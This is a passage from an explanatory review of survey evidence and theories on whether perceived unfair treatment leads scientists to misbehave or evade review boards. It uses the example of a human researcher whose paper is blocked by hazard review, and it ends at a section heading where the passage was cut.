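In this example, professors' views of the regulators have no effect on misbehavior. Among professors who consider their department unfair, 40% admit to misbehavior whatever they think of the regulators, and among the rest 20% do. But a researcher who ignored views of the department would find that 35% of those who consider the regulators unfair admit to misbehavior, compared with 23% of the others, an odds ratio of about 1.8. She might then advise the government to reform its rules, although this would not reduce misbehavior.

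If perceived unfairness by regulators is independently linked to misbehavior, the misbehavior need not be aimed at the regulators. Colquitt's earlier comparison of organizations and supervisors gave modest support to the idea that people retaliate against whoever treated them unfairly. But the much larger review by Colquitt and colleagues found that the links between justice and behavior were no stronger when the behavior was directed at whoever was responsible for the treatment.

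This finding matters for predicting evasion. A scientist who resents a review board may keep worse records or do less for her colleagues while still sending the board every form it requires. Another may mislead a board that has always treated her well because she is angry with her department.

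## Have other surveys found the same link?

Martinson's team ran both of the US surveys that linked unfair treatment to misbehavior. The closest independent check is a Dutch survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022), which asked academics in every field about their own conduct and about organizational justice. Those who felt more fairly treated admitted to slightly fewer questionable practices, but there was no clear link with fabrication or falsification.

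Other studies have had mixed results, partly because they asked about different things. *Perceptions and predictors of questionable research practices in the biological sciences* (Gordon and Harton, 2016) asked US biologists what they would do in six hypothetical cases and found that perceived justice did not predict their answers. *Reflexive Behaviour* (Heuritsch, 2021) asked astronomers how often misbehavior occurs in their field, and *Reflecting on motivations* (Heuritsch, 2023) reanalyzed the same survey with a different model. *Explaining variance in perceived research misbehavior* (Haven, Tijdink and colleagues, 2021) asked researchers in Amsterdam what they had seen others do. Martinson co-authored that study, so it is not fully independent of his US surveys. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* (Brooker and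 Allum, 2024), the largest study, asked respondents about their own conduct but had no scale for organizational justice.

| Study | Respondents (response rate) | Measure of fairness | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishna and colleagues | 6,813 Dutch academics (21% where known) | Distributive and procedural justice, merged | Own conduct | Small link with questionable practices; none detected with misconduct |
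| Gordon and Harton | 429 US biologists (40%) | Distributive and procedural justice, in department and university | Own intended conduct | No link in any scenario |
| Heuritsch, 2021 | 520 of 3,509 astronomers (about 25%) | Effort and reward; procedural justice in four processes | Perceived frequency in astronomy | Link for telescope time only |
| Heuritsch, 2023 | 586 astronomers from the same survey | Same | Same | Link for telescope time and peer review |
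| Haven and colleagues | 1,298 Amsterdam researchers (17%) | Research climate | Misbehavior seen in others | Climate explained 22% of the variance |
| Brooker and Allum | 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe | Single questions on collegiality and on handling breaches | Own conduct | Small links with both |

### What researchers admit to

The Dutch team invited academic researchers at all 15 of the country's universities and seven university medical centers. Only eight of the 22 institutions supported the survey and supplied staff email addresses. For the rest, the team took addresses from websites and published papers, so it could calculate a response rate only for the eight.

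Respondents rated how often they had engaged in each of 11 questionable practices in the past three years, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The 2002 survey had instead asked yes-or-no questions. The team counted a score of 5 or more as frequent, and 51 percent of respondents reported at least one frequent questionable practice.

For fabrication and falsification, the team used a randomized response method, which protects respondents by adding chance to their answers. In one simple version, each person secretly rolls a die, answers yes on a 1 and no on a 6 whatever the truth is, and answers honestly on any other number. Nobody can then tell whether a particular yes is a confession, but researchers can still estimate the total. Suppose that 20% of people answer yes. The die forced about 16.7% of them to do so, and the remaining 3.3% must come from the two-thirds who answered honestly:

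(0.200 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667 = 0.05

The Dutch team, which asked indirectly, estimated that 8.3% of respondents had committed fabrication or falsification at least once in three years. When Martinson's team asked US scientists directly in 2002, 0.3% admitted to falsifying data. The surveys differ in country, period and wording, but part of the gap probably comes from people who won't admit misconduct when asked directly.

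The team measured distributive and procedural justice with separate questions, as Martinson's team had. The two sets of answers correlated at more than 0.8, well above the 0.50 to 0.60 typical of other workplaces, so the team merged them into one scale. The Dutch results therefore cannot show whether unfair outcomes or unfair procedures matter more.

The table shows the results for justice beside those for publication pressure and commitment to scientific norms, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each figure is for a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of spread. About two-thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.

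| Outcome | Organizational justice | Publication pressure | Scientific norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for questionable practices (change in points) | −0.04 (−0.06 to −0.02) | +0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) | −0.12 (−0.13 to −0.10) |
| At least one frequent questionable practice (odds ratio) | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.98) | 1.22 (1.14 to 1.30) | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.93) |
| Fabrication or falsification (odds ratio) | 0.96 (0.67 to 1.38) | 1.09 (0.75 to 1.59) | 0.79 (0.63 to 1.00) |

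The Dutch paper's abstract omits the results for justice, perhaps because the association is so modest. An odds ratio of 0.91 means that if 51% of researchers with an average sense of fairness frequently engage in a questionable practice, about 49% of those one standard deviation above the average do, and about 54% of those one standard deviation below it. Even if unfairness were the cause, a dean who made a resentful department feel much more fairly treated could expect only a small improvement in its conduct.

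The result for misconduct is inconclusive. For each standard deviation increase in perceived justice, the confidence interval runs from a third lower odds of misconduct to 38% higher odds. The data are therefore compatible with no link, or with one several times stronger than the link for questionable practices. The interval is wide partly because the randomized method protects respondents with chance answers, which make the estimate less precise. Only two factors in the study were clearly linked to misconduct. Researchers who were more committed to scientific norms, and those who thought reviewers were likely to detect questionable practices, had lower odds of having fabricated or falsified.

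Comparisons between fields show the opposite pattern. Scholars in the arts and humanities gave their organizations the lowest marks for justice, 3.9 out of 7 compared with 4.4 overall, but only 42% of them reported a frequent questionable practice, compared with 55% in the life and medical sciences. Much of this gap may exist because many of the practices in the survey do not arise in the humanities. For instance, 72% of humanities scholars said that failing to submit negative results for publication did not apply to them. The small link with justice appears in comparisons of individuals that take their fields into account.

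Brooker and Allum's data come from a 2021 survey that asked researchers who had published in indexed journals how often they had engaged in eight questionable practices. One of these, carrying out research without the required ethical approval, is close to evasion of review, but Brooker and Allum averaged it with the other seven, so their model gives no separate result for it.

Two of their questions come close to measuring organizational justice. One asked respondents how well their workplace matched a description of a collegial one, free of harmful publication pressure, power imbalances and conflict. Each standard deviation of agreement was associated with 0.10 standard deviations less questionable practice. The other described a workplace where researchers can raise concerns in confidence and where breaches of integrity are "detected and sanctioned in a fair and standardized way". For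 this description the figure was 0.08, or 0.05 once the model included collegiality. Both descriptions combine several things, so a respondent could agree with the second because her university has a good confidential adviser, regardless of what she thinks of its investigations.

The collegiality result also bears on the 2006 hypothesis that unfair treatment matters more to scientists whose place in the profession is insecure, although collegiality is broader than fairness. Heuritsch says the 2006 paper found this pattern, but the paper's abstract does not report it. In Brooker and Allum's data, a collegial workplace was associated with 0.12 standard deviations less questionable practice among early-career researchers with permanent contracts, compared with about 0.07 in mid-career and 0.06 in late career. The association was slightly stronger still for people on temporary contracts. Researchers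 in insecure jobs may have more to lose in a hostile department.

Brooker and Allum also found that differences between organizations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in questionable practices. If some universities were much fairer than others, and fairness strongly affected conduct, average levels of misbehavior should differ more than this between universities. But people in the same university can have very different department heads, and colleagues in one department may disagree about whether its head is fair. The finding therefore casts more doubt on the effect of a university's general fairness than on the effect of individual grievances.

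### What researchers say they would do

Gordon and Harton invited 4,556 faculty members in biology, psychology, sociology and social work at US universities, and 1,735 took part. Their 2016 poster reports on the 429 biologists. Each biologist read six short scenarios in which a researcher does something questionable, and estimated the likelihood of doing the same, from 0% to 100%. The biologists also rated how wrong and how harmful the act was, how ashamed they would feel, and how likely they thought they were to be caught and punished.

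In one scenario from the pilot study for *Perceptions of research misconduct* (Gordon and Harton, 2015), a researcher lets a student add a new age group to a study without asking the IRB. The 20 biologists who rated it gave an average likelihood of 14%, and the 48 social scientists gave 10%. In the main survey, the biologists were less likely to say they would change a study without IRB approval than to say they would delete suspicious data, act on a conflict of interest or overlook a possible billing error.

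The 14% is the average likelihood biologists gave of bypassing the board, not the share who would do it. The average could be 14% if 100 people each thought they were unlikely to do it, or if 14 were certain they would and 86 were certain they would not. The pilot answers varied widely, so some biologists probably gave fairly high figures while most stayed near zero.

Neither distributive nor procedural justice, in the department or the university, predicted answers to any scenario, but moral judgment and expected shame consistently did. In the IRB scenario, for example, biologists who were one standard deviation above average in how wrong they considered the act rated themselves about 0.29 standard deviations less likely to do it. For expected shame, the difference was 0.22.

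This result is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because the sample was too small to reliably detect a link of the size other surveys suggest. With 429 people, researchers can distinguish a standardized coefficient from zero only if it is at least about 0.1. The Dutch odds ratio of 0.91 corresponds very roughly to a coefficient of 0.05, which a study of this size would detect only about one time in five. However, the study tested four justice scores against six scenarios, making 24 tests. The tests all used the same people, so their results tended to agree, but a strong link should have shown up in at least one of them.

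The ratings of wrongness and shame may also have hidden an effect of injustice. A biologist who resents her university might come to see its rules as less binding, and so be more willing to skip the board because she thinks doing so is not very wrong. If Gordon and Harton tested justice in a model that already included those ratings, they compared people who found the act equally wrong, and this effect would have disappeared. The poster gives no coefficients for justice, so readers cannot check how close to zero they were.

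Grievances may also affect questionnaire answers less than they affect behavior at work. Gordon and Harton asked biologists how fair their own departments and universities were, but the scenarios were about someone else's project. A professor who is furious with her dean has no reason to take it out on a fictional review board, but she might behave differently toward a real one if the dean had just turned down her request for more staff.

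In the pilot study's justice questions, respondents rated whether resources had gone to people according to their effort, contributions and accomplishments. They also rated whether the procedures for allocating resources were unbiased, consistent, accurate and ethical, and whether they could influence or appeal the decisions. These questions closely follow Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average score for procedures was 4.3 for departments and 3.2 for universities, so there was considerable dissatisfaction.

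All of these questions were about money, space and similar resources, so the IRB result suggests that biologists who resented how their university divided resources were no more willing than others to bypass its review board. Gordon and Harton did not ask whether biologists thought the board itself was unfair, which is the grievance most likely to make someone bypass it.

The pilot also suggests that the details of a scenario can affect answers more than anything about the reader's workplace. Social scientists gave an average likelihood of 62% that they would write a peer review to their own advantage, compared with 8% among biologists, who read a different story. Gordon and Harton warned that a larger sample might give different results.

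### What researchers see around them

In the Amsterdam survey, Haven and colleagues asked each respondent whether they had observed others engaging in 20 practices, drawn at random from a list of 60. They measured research climate with a version of the questionnaire that US researchers had tested at academic health centers in 2009. Differences in how respondents rated their research climate accounted for 22% of the variance in how much misbehavior they reported seeing.

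Views about publishing, including how stressful it was, explained 16% of the variance, and gender, rank and field explained 7%. These shares overlap because people who liked their research climate also tended to have fewer complaints about publishing. All the factors together explained 34%. Adding the publication questions to a model that already included the other factors raised the total by less than three percentage points.

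A figure of 22% corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.5, roughly ten times the Dutch link between justice and admitted misbehavior. Most of the difference probably comes from the surveys' questions. The climate questionnaire covers suspicion among colleagues and whether the department values honesty. If a researcher says that her colleagues distrust each other and that she has seen them cut corners, both answers describe the same department. The Dutch survey compared how people felt they were treated with what they admitted doing themselves.

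The separate parts of the climate questionnaire support this reading. The part on obstacles to integrity, such as funding pressure and suspicion, explained 17% of the variance by itself, the part on departmental norms 15%, and the part on relations between supervisors and the people they supervise 11%. "Regulatory Quality", judging by its name the part closest to research oversight, explained only 5%. The 5% fell to about 1% when Haven's team weighted each practice by how much damage respondents thought it did.

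Observed misbehavior is not a reliable substitute for admitted misbehavior, because the two can vary with seniority in opposite directions. Senior researchers in Amsterdam reported seeing more misbehavior than PhD students did. But in the Dutch national survey, PhD candidates and junior researchers had 16% higher odds of admitting to a frequent questionable practice than postdocs and assistant professors, and Brooker and Allum also found more admitted misbehavior among early-career researchers. Haven and colleagues suggest that juniors may be more honest about themselves, while seniors are just as critical of their colleagues. Senior researchers have also worked with more people, so they have had more chances to see misbehavior.

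Later writers sometimes overlook this distinction. *Scientific misconduct, questionable research practices, and research climate*, an overview of research on integrity, describes the Amsterdam outcome as "self-reported misbehaviour", although the respondents were reporting on other people. A reader would wrongly conclude that researchers in a poor climate had admitted to more misbehaviour of their own.

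The astronomy survey has the same limitation. Heuritsch asked how often 18 kinds of behavior occur in astronomy, and some were far from misconduct. The most common was proposing a study question only because the topic is "hot", with an average score of 3.9 on a five-point scale, while fabrication and falsification together scored 1.95. The survey is still useful because Heuritsch distinguished four processes that astronomers might consider unfair: how institutions allocate resources, how journals review papers, how funders award grants, and how observatories award telescope time. The survey measured distributive justice with an adapted version of Siegrist's effort-reward questionnaire.

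The table compares the two analyses. Each figure shows how many points perceived misbehavior changes, on the five-point scale, when the factor rises by one point. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no link. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Factor | 2021 analysis | 2023 analysis |
|---|---|---|
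| Fairness of peer review | −0.054 (0.135) | −0.093 (0.014) |
| Fairness of telescope time | −0.113 (0.005) | −0.145 (below 0.001) |
| Fairness of grants | −0.004 (0.903) | −0.031 (0.380) |
| Fairness of resource allocation | +0.090 (0.192) | +0.009 (0.800) |
| Reward from work | −0.135 (0.066) | −0.071 (0.060) |
| Publication pressure | +0.375 (below 0.001) | +0.262 (below 0.001) |

Both the 2021 and 2023 analyses suggest that astronomers who consider peer review fair see slightly less misbehavior. The association was statistically significant only in the 2023 analysis, but the two estimates are compatible because their 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap (about −0.13 to 0.02 in 2021 and −0.17 to −0.02 in 2023).

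Differences between the models probably explain why the estimate changed. The 2021 analysis used structural equation modeling, which estimates the attitude behind a set of answers and is meant to remove the noise in individual questions. The 2023 analysis used ordinary regression on respondents' scores and added seven measures of why astronomers choose their profession and publish papers. It also included 66 more people. The estimate for publication pressure was larger in the 2021 analysis. Astronomers who feel more pressure to publish also consider peer review less fair, so a larger estimate for pressure leaves less of the misbehavior to be explained by views of peer review.

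The perceived fairness of telescope time allocation was linked to misbehavior in both analyses, but the perceived fairness of grant allocation was not linked to it in either. Telescope time and grants are both scarce resources that committees award through competition, so if unfair allocation generally led to misbehavior, both should show a link. Astronomers may care more about telescope time because they cannot observe without it. The four fairness scores also overlap, which makes their separate estimates unreliable and could explain the difference.

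The models also left out most respondents, because each model needed complete answers. Of the 3,509 astronomers who answered at least part of the survey, Heuritsch could use 520 in the first analysis and 586 in the second. Only people who had applied for a grant in the previous five years received the questions about grants, and the same was true of telescope time. An astronomer who had stopped applying because she thought the competition was rigged would therefore be missing from the models.

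### Publication pressure

Publication pressure has been linked to misbehavior more consistently than injustice has. It was associated with more admitted misbehavior in the Dutch survey and more perceived misbehavior in both astronomy analyses. In *Why researchers cut corners*, Brooker (2026) found a similar association among 3,050 researchers, with each additional standard deviation of pressure associated with 0.12 standard deviations more questionable practice. The respondents were volunteers from the 2021 survey, and 19% of those he invited took part. Brooker measured pressure, motives, personality and scientific norms, but not how fairly respondents felt treated, so his study did not test the link with injustice.

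He also found that researchers who were more committed to universalism, the norm that scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria, reported fewer questionable practices. The link between publication pressure and misbehavior also seemed slightly weaker among them, although the confidence interval for that difference reached zero. Universalism is a kind of fairness, but holding the norm is different from believing that scientists follow it. Someone who holds it strongly may even be quicker to notice when a reviewer breaks it.

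The connection between pressure and injustice makes the Dutch result harder to interpret, because the model also included publication pressure, competition, mentoring, the perceived conduct of peers and five other factors. If pressure to publish makes people both resentful and careless, the team was right to hold it constant, because otherwise the model would attribute the effect of the pressure to the resentment. But if a department head gives the best projects to a favorite and expects everyone else to publish just as much, the unfair treatment creates the pressure. Holding pressure constant would then remove part of the effect of the unfair treatment, and the odds ratio of 0.91 would understate how much it matters.

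In the 2021 model, Heuritsch assumed that pressure affects how fair astronomers think their institutions are, and found that astronomers under more pressure rated all four processes as less fair. A survey at one point in time would show the same correlation if perceived unfairness increased the pressure instead.

### Who replied

Most people invited to these surveys did not answer. Martinson's team received usable questionnaires from 47% of the scientists it reached in 2002, but response rates were only around 20% in Amsterdam, in Brooker's 2026 study, and at the Dutch institutions where the rate is known. Low response rates make estimates of the prevalence of misbehavior less reliable. They can also make misbehavior appear linked to injustice when it isn't, as in the following example with invented figures.

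| Invented example | Feel fairly treated | Feel unfairly treated |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 500 | 500 |
| Have misbehaved | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) |
| Have misbehaved and reply | 15 | 30 |
| Have not misbehaved and reply | 70 | 70 |
| Share of replies that admit misbehavior | 18% | 30% |

In this example, injustice is unrelated to misbehavior, since 30% of researchers have misbehaved whether or not they feel fairly treated. Everyone is equally likely to reply except those who have misbehaved and feel fairly treated, who are half as likely. They may see nothing to gain from confessing, while those with a grievance may want to explain why they misbehaved. Among the 185 people who reply, the odds ratio is 2, far larger than any in the Dutch data.

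The bias could equally hide a real link, if resentful researchers who have misbehaved ignore the invitation because they distrust anything their university supports. Gopalakrishna's team could not check how well its respondents represented Dutch academics, because no national figures matched its criteria for taking part. Even matching figures would cover only things like age, rank and field, and would not show whether nonrespondents felt wronged or had misbehaved.

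## Why would unfair treatment lead a researcher to break rules?

Surveys that link perceived injustice to misbehavior seldom show why the two go together. Lambert and Degn (2026), in *Shaping the Field*, found that only 70 of 472 articles on research integrity from 2010 to 2023 used an explicit theory. Psychologists and sociologists have proposed at least six explanations, which differ on which rule an aggrieved researcher is likely to break. This difference matters because a researcher who reacts to an unfair hazard review by working less does far less harm than one who hides her next project from the reviewers.

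Suppose a researcher at an AI company spends a year on a paper and submits it for hazard review. Two weeks later she receives a one-line message saying she may not publish it. The reviewers give no reason, and the company has no appeals process. A month earlier, the reviewers cleared a colleague's paper that seemed to her just as risky. She could accept the decision, complain, work less, resign, or falsify data to get a replacement paper out quickly. She could also evade review by posting the paper under another name or misdescribing her next project to the reviewers.

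### Equity theory

According to Adams's equity theory, a person whose ratio of reward to effort differs from someone else's will try to correct the imbalance. Say that a researcher and her colleague each put in 10 units of effort, but he gets 10 units of reward and she gets 5. His ratio is 1 and hers is 0.5. She can match his ratio by cutting her effort to 5 or by raising her reward to 10.

She could cut her effort by slacking, or raise her reward by padding an expense claim, demanding authorship of a paper she barely worked on, or exaggerating her next results. Posting the blocked paper would also raise her reward by bringing her the credit she lost, but equity theory gives no particular reason to expect this over the other options. *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice* (Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues, 2001) repeats an old criticism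 that the theory is of little use for predicting what people will do about an imbalance.

The theory predicts more clearly whether she will react at all. If the reviewers had blocked her colleague's paper too, her ratio of reward to effort would match her colleague's and she would have nothing to correct, even if both decisions were arbitrary. The missing explanation should make no difference either, because the theory compares only effort and reward.

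### Retaliation

A person who retaliates wants to hurt whoever is to blame, even if she gains nothing by it, so she must first decide who is to blame. In the psychologist Robert Folger's fairness theory, which Cropanzano and colleagues describe, people blame someone for a bad outcome after making three judgments: that they would have been better off otherwise, that the other party could have acted differently, and that it should have. An explanation mainly affects the second judgment. If reviewers tell a researcher that a government order prohibits publication, she may be just as disappointed but has less reason to blame them. If they tell her nothing, she can assume they had a choice.

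Skarlicki and Folger (1997), in *Retaliation in the Workplace*, asked two groups of workers for examples of how people at a US manufacturing plant got even, and used them to list 17 behaviors. The list included destructive acts, such as damaging equipment on purpose, as well as disobeying a supervisor's instructions, withholding information from a coworker and intentionally working slowly. Employees rated how often a randomly assigned coworker on the same shift had done each one in the past month, and how fair their own pay, the company's procedures and their supervisor's treatment of them were. Usable answers came from 167 of the 240 employees.

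The table shows how much the retaliation score changed, on a five-point scale, for each additional point of pay fairness.

| | Supervisor treats employee well | Supervisor treats employee badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fair procedures | −0.01 | +0.21 |
| Unfair procedures | −0.11 | −0.38 |

Employees who thought their pay was unfair retaliated more if they also had unfair procedures and a bad supervisor. The estimate for this group, −0.38, was the only one statistically distinguishable from zero. Skarlicki and Folger concluded that fair procedures and decent treatment can substitute for each other. The evidence is weaker that decent treatment can make up for unfair procedures than that fair procedures can make up for bad treatment. For employees with unfair procedures and a good supervisor, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.58 to 0.36, so unfair pay may have mattered as much to them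 as to the worst-treated group.

The researcher with the blocked paper has all three complaints: a bad outcome, no appeal and no explanation. Retaliation theory therefore predicts a strong reaction, and probably a hidden one, because people with less power than whoever wronged them tend to get even indirectly. If she blames the reviewers, she might work slowly on projects they care about or leave things out when they ask her questions. She would be more likely to neglect her manager's favorite project if she blames the manager for failing to defend the paper.

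The plant study cannot show how often people respond covertly, because Skarlicki and Folger kept only behaviors that a coworker could readily observe. The large review by Colquitt and colleagues found little support for the idea that people aim their response at whoever wronged them.

### Strain

General strain theory, from the sociology of crime, holds that stress a person cannot cope with produces anger, depression, anxiety or envy. These feelings create "pressure for corrective action", in the words of one study in Lambert and Degn's review. The phrase resembles the "corrective responses" that Martinson's team predicted in 2005.

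The rule a person breaks depends on what would relieve the strain. If a hazard review blocks a researcher's paper and she needs a publication before her performance review in March, falsifying data in a quick replacement would solve her problem. Evading the hazard review would solve it only if she could publish the blocked paper under her own name, which would expose her at once. If the decision leaves her depressed rather than angry, she may stop working.

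In this theory, unfairness is one of many sources of strain. A fair, well-explained rejection or a failed experiment would leave the researcher facing the same deadline. But the theory fits the result from the 2006–2007 survey that unfairness was more closely linked to misbehavior among overcommitted scientists, who presumably find it hardest to cope.

### Group value

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people care about procedures partly as a sign of where they stand in a group. If a committee sends the researcher a one-line refusal instead of hearing her out, she may conclude that the company doesn't value her. She then becomes less attached to it and less willing to follow its rules for its sake.

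A researcher who is treated unfairly can be expected to become less loyal in general. She may skip security training, do fewer favors for colleagues, look for another job, and take less care over hazard review forms. She is likely to evade hazard review, but also to break company rules that have nothing to do with the reviewers.

She also belongs to the scientific profession, and she learns nothing about her standing there from the company's message. She may therefore mislead the company's reviewers but still report her data honestly. She would be more likely to break scientific rules if a journal had treated her the same way. The 2002 survey fits this explanation fairly well, because it concerned how science distributes resources and mostly recorded breaches of scientific rules. The 2006 paper's identity hypothesis rests on similar reasoning, since someone unsure of her place in the profession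 has more reason to look for signs of it in how others treat her.

Lind's later work also predicts that the timing of unfair treatment matters. According to Cropanzano and colleagues, people who must submit to an authority worry that it could exploit them, but they rarely know enough to judge whether they can trust it, so they use fairness as a shortcut. They give more weight to what they learn first. A researcher whose first three reviews were fair might dismiss the blocked paper as a lapse, while one who was treated this way in her first month might distrust the reviewers for years. The same research suggests that procedures matter more when the authority belongs to one's own group, so a snub from fellow researchers should do more damage than one from outside lawyers.

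### Legitimacy

People often obey an authority because they believe it has the right to decide, even if they dislike the decision. On this account, they stop believing this when the authority's procedures are unfair. A researcher who is treated unfairly in a hazard review comes to see it as a few people imposing their opinions, and she no longer feels a duty to comply with it.

This explanation most directly predicts evasion of the review itself. The researcher has lost respect for the reviewers, but her duty to keep accurate records does not come from them, so her data should be as reliable as before. She may leave her next project off the form without being angry, simply because she thinks she can judge the hazard better than they can.

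A researcher who loses respect for the reviewers has one less reason to obey them, but that alone doesn't give her a reason to disobey. If she privately agrees that the paper is dangerous, she will leave it unpublished whatever she thinks of the procedure. If she wants to publish, the prospect of punishment holds her back. According to deterrence theory, punishment works best when it is certain, severe and swift, so the effectiveness of a review she considers illegitimate would depend on how well it is enforced.

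She may also resist openly rather than evade the rules. Cropanzano and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which people accepted a disadvantage they considered legitimate or stable. When they did not consider it so, they were more likely to imagine alternatives, and some then acted collectively. In the company, that could mean petitioning for an appeals process.

### Neutralization

Most people who break a rule believe in it at least partly, and need a way to avoid feeling guilty. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five excuses that young offenders used, which they called techniques of neutralization. Offenders deny responsibility, deny that anyone was hurt, say the victim deserved it, attack the people who condemn them, or appeal to a higher loyalty.

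A researcher whose paper has been blocked can use several of these excuses. She can tell herself that the reviewers are biased (an attack on those who would condemn her), that science depends on openness (a higher loyalty), and that a rival laboratory will publish the same result by summer (a denial of harm). These excuses work much less well for falsifying data, since inventing results is hard to reconcile with a commitment to openness.

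In this account, the researcher already had a reason to break the rule, because she wanted to publish, and unfair treatment removed the guilt that was stopping her. A colleague who received the same message but cared little about his paper would not need the excuse. The theory also allows for the opposite order, in which someone evades a review for convenience and only afterwards decides that it was unfair.

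*Predicting self-reported research misconduct and questionable research practices in university students* lists techniques of neutralization among the theories that researchers have successfully applied to academic dishonesty. It adds that few studies have tried to predict fabrication, falsification or questionable research practices by students, so most of that success has been with other kinds of cheating.

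### Comparing the predictions

The explanations also imply different remedies for the researcher's grievance.

| Explanation | Most likely response | Evasion of this review? | What should prevent the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Works less, or takes extra credit or money | Possible, to recover lost credit | Counting the blocked paper toward promotion |
| Retaliation | Covertly harms whoever she blames | Likely if she blames the reviewers | An honest explanation |
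| Strain | Falsifies data for a quick replacement, or stops working | Unlikely | A later deadline |
| Group value | Neglects company rules in general, or resigns | Likely, along with other breaches | Hearing her before deciding |
| Legitimacy | Ignores the reviewers when she disagrees with them | Likely, and mainly this rule | An independent appeal |
| Neutralization | Breaks a rule she already wanted to break | Likely if she still wants to publish | Reasons that make the harm hard to deny |

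Surveys could separate some of these explanations by comparing which rules the same people break. If legitimacy matters, researchers who distrust a review board should get around it more often than others but keep equally good records. If strain matters most, they should keep worse records, but their dealings with the board might not suffer. Most existing surveys instead combined many kinds of misbehavior into one score. Gordon and Harton kept their scenarios separate but did not ask how fair the review was.

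### Fear of exploitation

Three studies examined knowledge hiding, which means deliberately withholding or concealing knowledge that someone else has requested. This behavior is closer to the concealment that evasion requires. In *Among Us*, Altenmüller, Fligge and Gollwitzer (2023) asked whether researchers are more inclined to hide knowledge if they have a lasting fear that others will exploit them, a trait psychologists call victim sensitivity.

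In the first study, 93 German researchers answered questions about this fear and then recalled an occasion when they had trusted someone who might have taken advantage of them. Half of them, chosen at random, wrote about what they as individuals could do about wasted paper and fake news. The rest wrote about what scientists like them could do, which was meant to remind them that they were researchers. All then rated how suspicious they were of other people and how they would respond to a colleague's request for expertise or data, for example by pretending not to have it.

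The reminder could have made researchers either more or less willing to share knowledge. People usually trust members of their own group more when they are thinking of themselves as members, which should make them more willing to share. But researchers also compete for jobs and grants, and the reminder might bring that to mind. It seemed to make matters worse in the first study, where suspicious researchers were more inclined to hide knowledge only if they had received the reminder. In a second study, of 97 researchers, those who received the reminder described themselves as less warm, though no less competent, which may help explain the effect.

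For the third study, the team registered its plan before collecting data and recruited 272 researchers in Europe, North America and Australia. The table compares this study with the first and shows 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | First study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between fear of exploitation and hiding | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.50) | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.29) |
| Correlation between suspicion and hiding | 0.32 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.53) |
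| Extra effect of suspicion after the reminder | 0.48 (0.20 to 0.76) | 0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19) |

The links with fear and suspicion appeared again, but the effect of the reminder did not. The two intervals in the last row do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference if both studies measured the same effect. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on country or discipline. Among the 87 Germans in the third study, the estimate was 0.18, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The reminder also did not change how researchers described themselves. These results give little reason to expect that appealing to researchers' professional identity would make them more open or more secretive.

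In the third study, each extra point of fear was associated with 0.31 points more suspicion, and each extra point of suspicion with 0.28 points more hiding. The product of the two, about 0.09, was essentially the whole link between fear and hiding. This suggests another motive, precaution, which the six explanations mostly leave out. If the researcher suspects that a reviewer passed her idea to a rival team, she may tell the reviewers less next time simply to protect herself. Scientists in Martinson's focus groups had a similar fear that grant reviewers stole ideas.

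The studies still provide only indirect evidence about evading a review. They measured a personality trait rather than unfair treatment by an organization, and respondents imagined refusing a colleague, who has no authority over them, rather than a required reviewer. All participants recalled a risk of exploitation, so the studies cannot show whether recalling it increased hiding. Average hiding scores were close to the bottom of the scale. In the third study, only about 3% of the researchers contacted completed the questionnaire, and the most suspicious people may have been the least likely to do so.

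### One fraud, six partial explanations

The case of Diederik Stapel shows how hard it is to pick a single explanation for misconduct. Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, invented or altered the data behind 55 publications before three younger colleagues exposed him in 2011. Haven, who led the Amsterdam survey, and René van Woudenberg later applied six theories to his fraud, in a study that Lambert and Degn review. The theories were strain, organizational justice, rational calculation, bad character, fear of loss, and management by performance targets. Haven and van Woudenberg concluded that each could only partly explain the fraud.

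Explaining Stapel's misconduct by injustice would require some sign that his universities had treated him badly. The official investigation instead found that he was powerful at Tilburg and had been a "golden boy" in Amsterdam. Stapel's account of constant stress gives some support to strain as an explanation, but he wrote that the stress came after he had begun to alter data. Working conditions cannot fully explain his misconduct either, since his colleagues shared many of them and, as far as anyone knows, did not invent data.

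Stapel's case is weak evidence against the importance of injustice, because a famous professor is more likely than a neglected postdoctoral fellow to attract a long public investigation. The case mainly shows that partial explanations can combine. Of the six explanations Haven and van Woudenberg considered, they found that only two, rational calculation and fear of loss, were incompatible with each other. For the researcher with the blocked paper, strain could supply a motive, lost legitimacy could remove her sense of duty, and an excuse could relieve her guilt.

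With so many compatible explanations, it is also easy to find one that fits any result. Lambert and Degn compared eight studies of whether pressure causes misconduct and found that scholars using different theories reached opposite conclusions. Several argued that pressure leads to misconduct, while two economists used game theory to argue that "publish or perish" may reduce it, because more publishing brings more scrutiny from peers. The studies also differed in method, since some surveyed scientists and the economists built a mathematical model. But studies of injustice would face the same problem, because at least one of the six explanations would fit whether resentful researchers worked less, falsified data or evaded review. Such a result would favor one explanation over the others only if investigators had predicted beforehand which rule people would break.

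## Does perceived injustice cause misbehavior?

The six explanations mostly assume that unfair treatment comes first and misbehavior follows. The surveys of scientists cannot confirm that order, because respondents answered questions about fairness and their own conduct at the same time. Other explanations would account for the same link even if unfair treatment never led anyone to break a rule, and most of them would make the effect of unfair treatment look larger than it is.

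### Other explanations for the link

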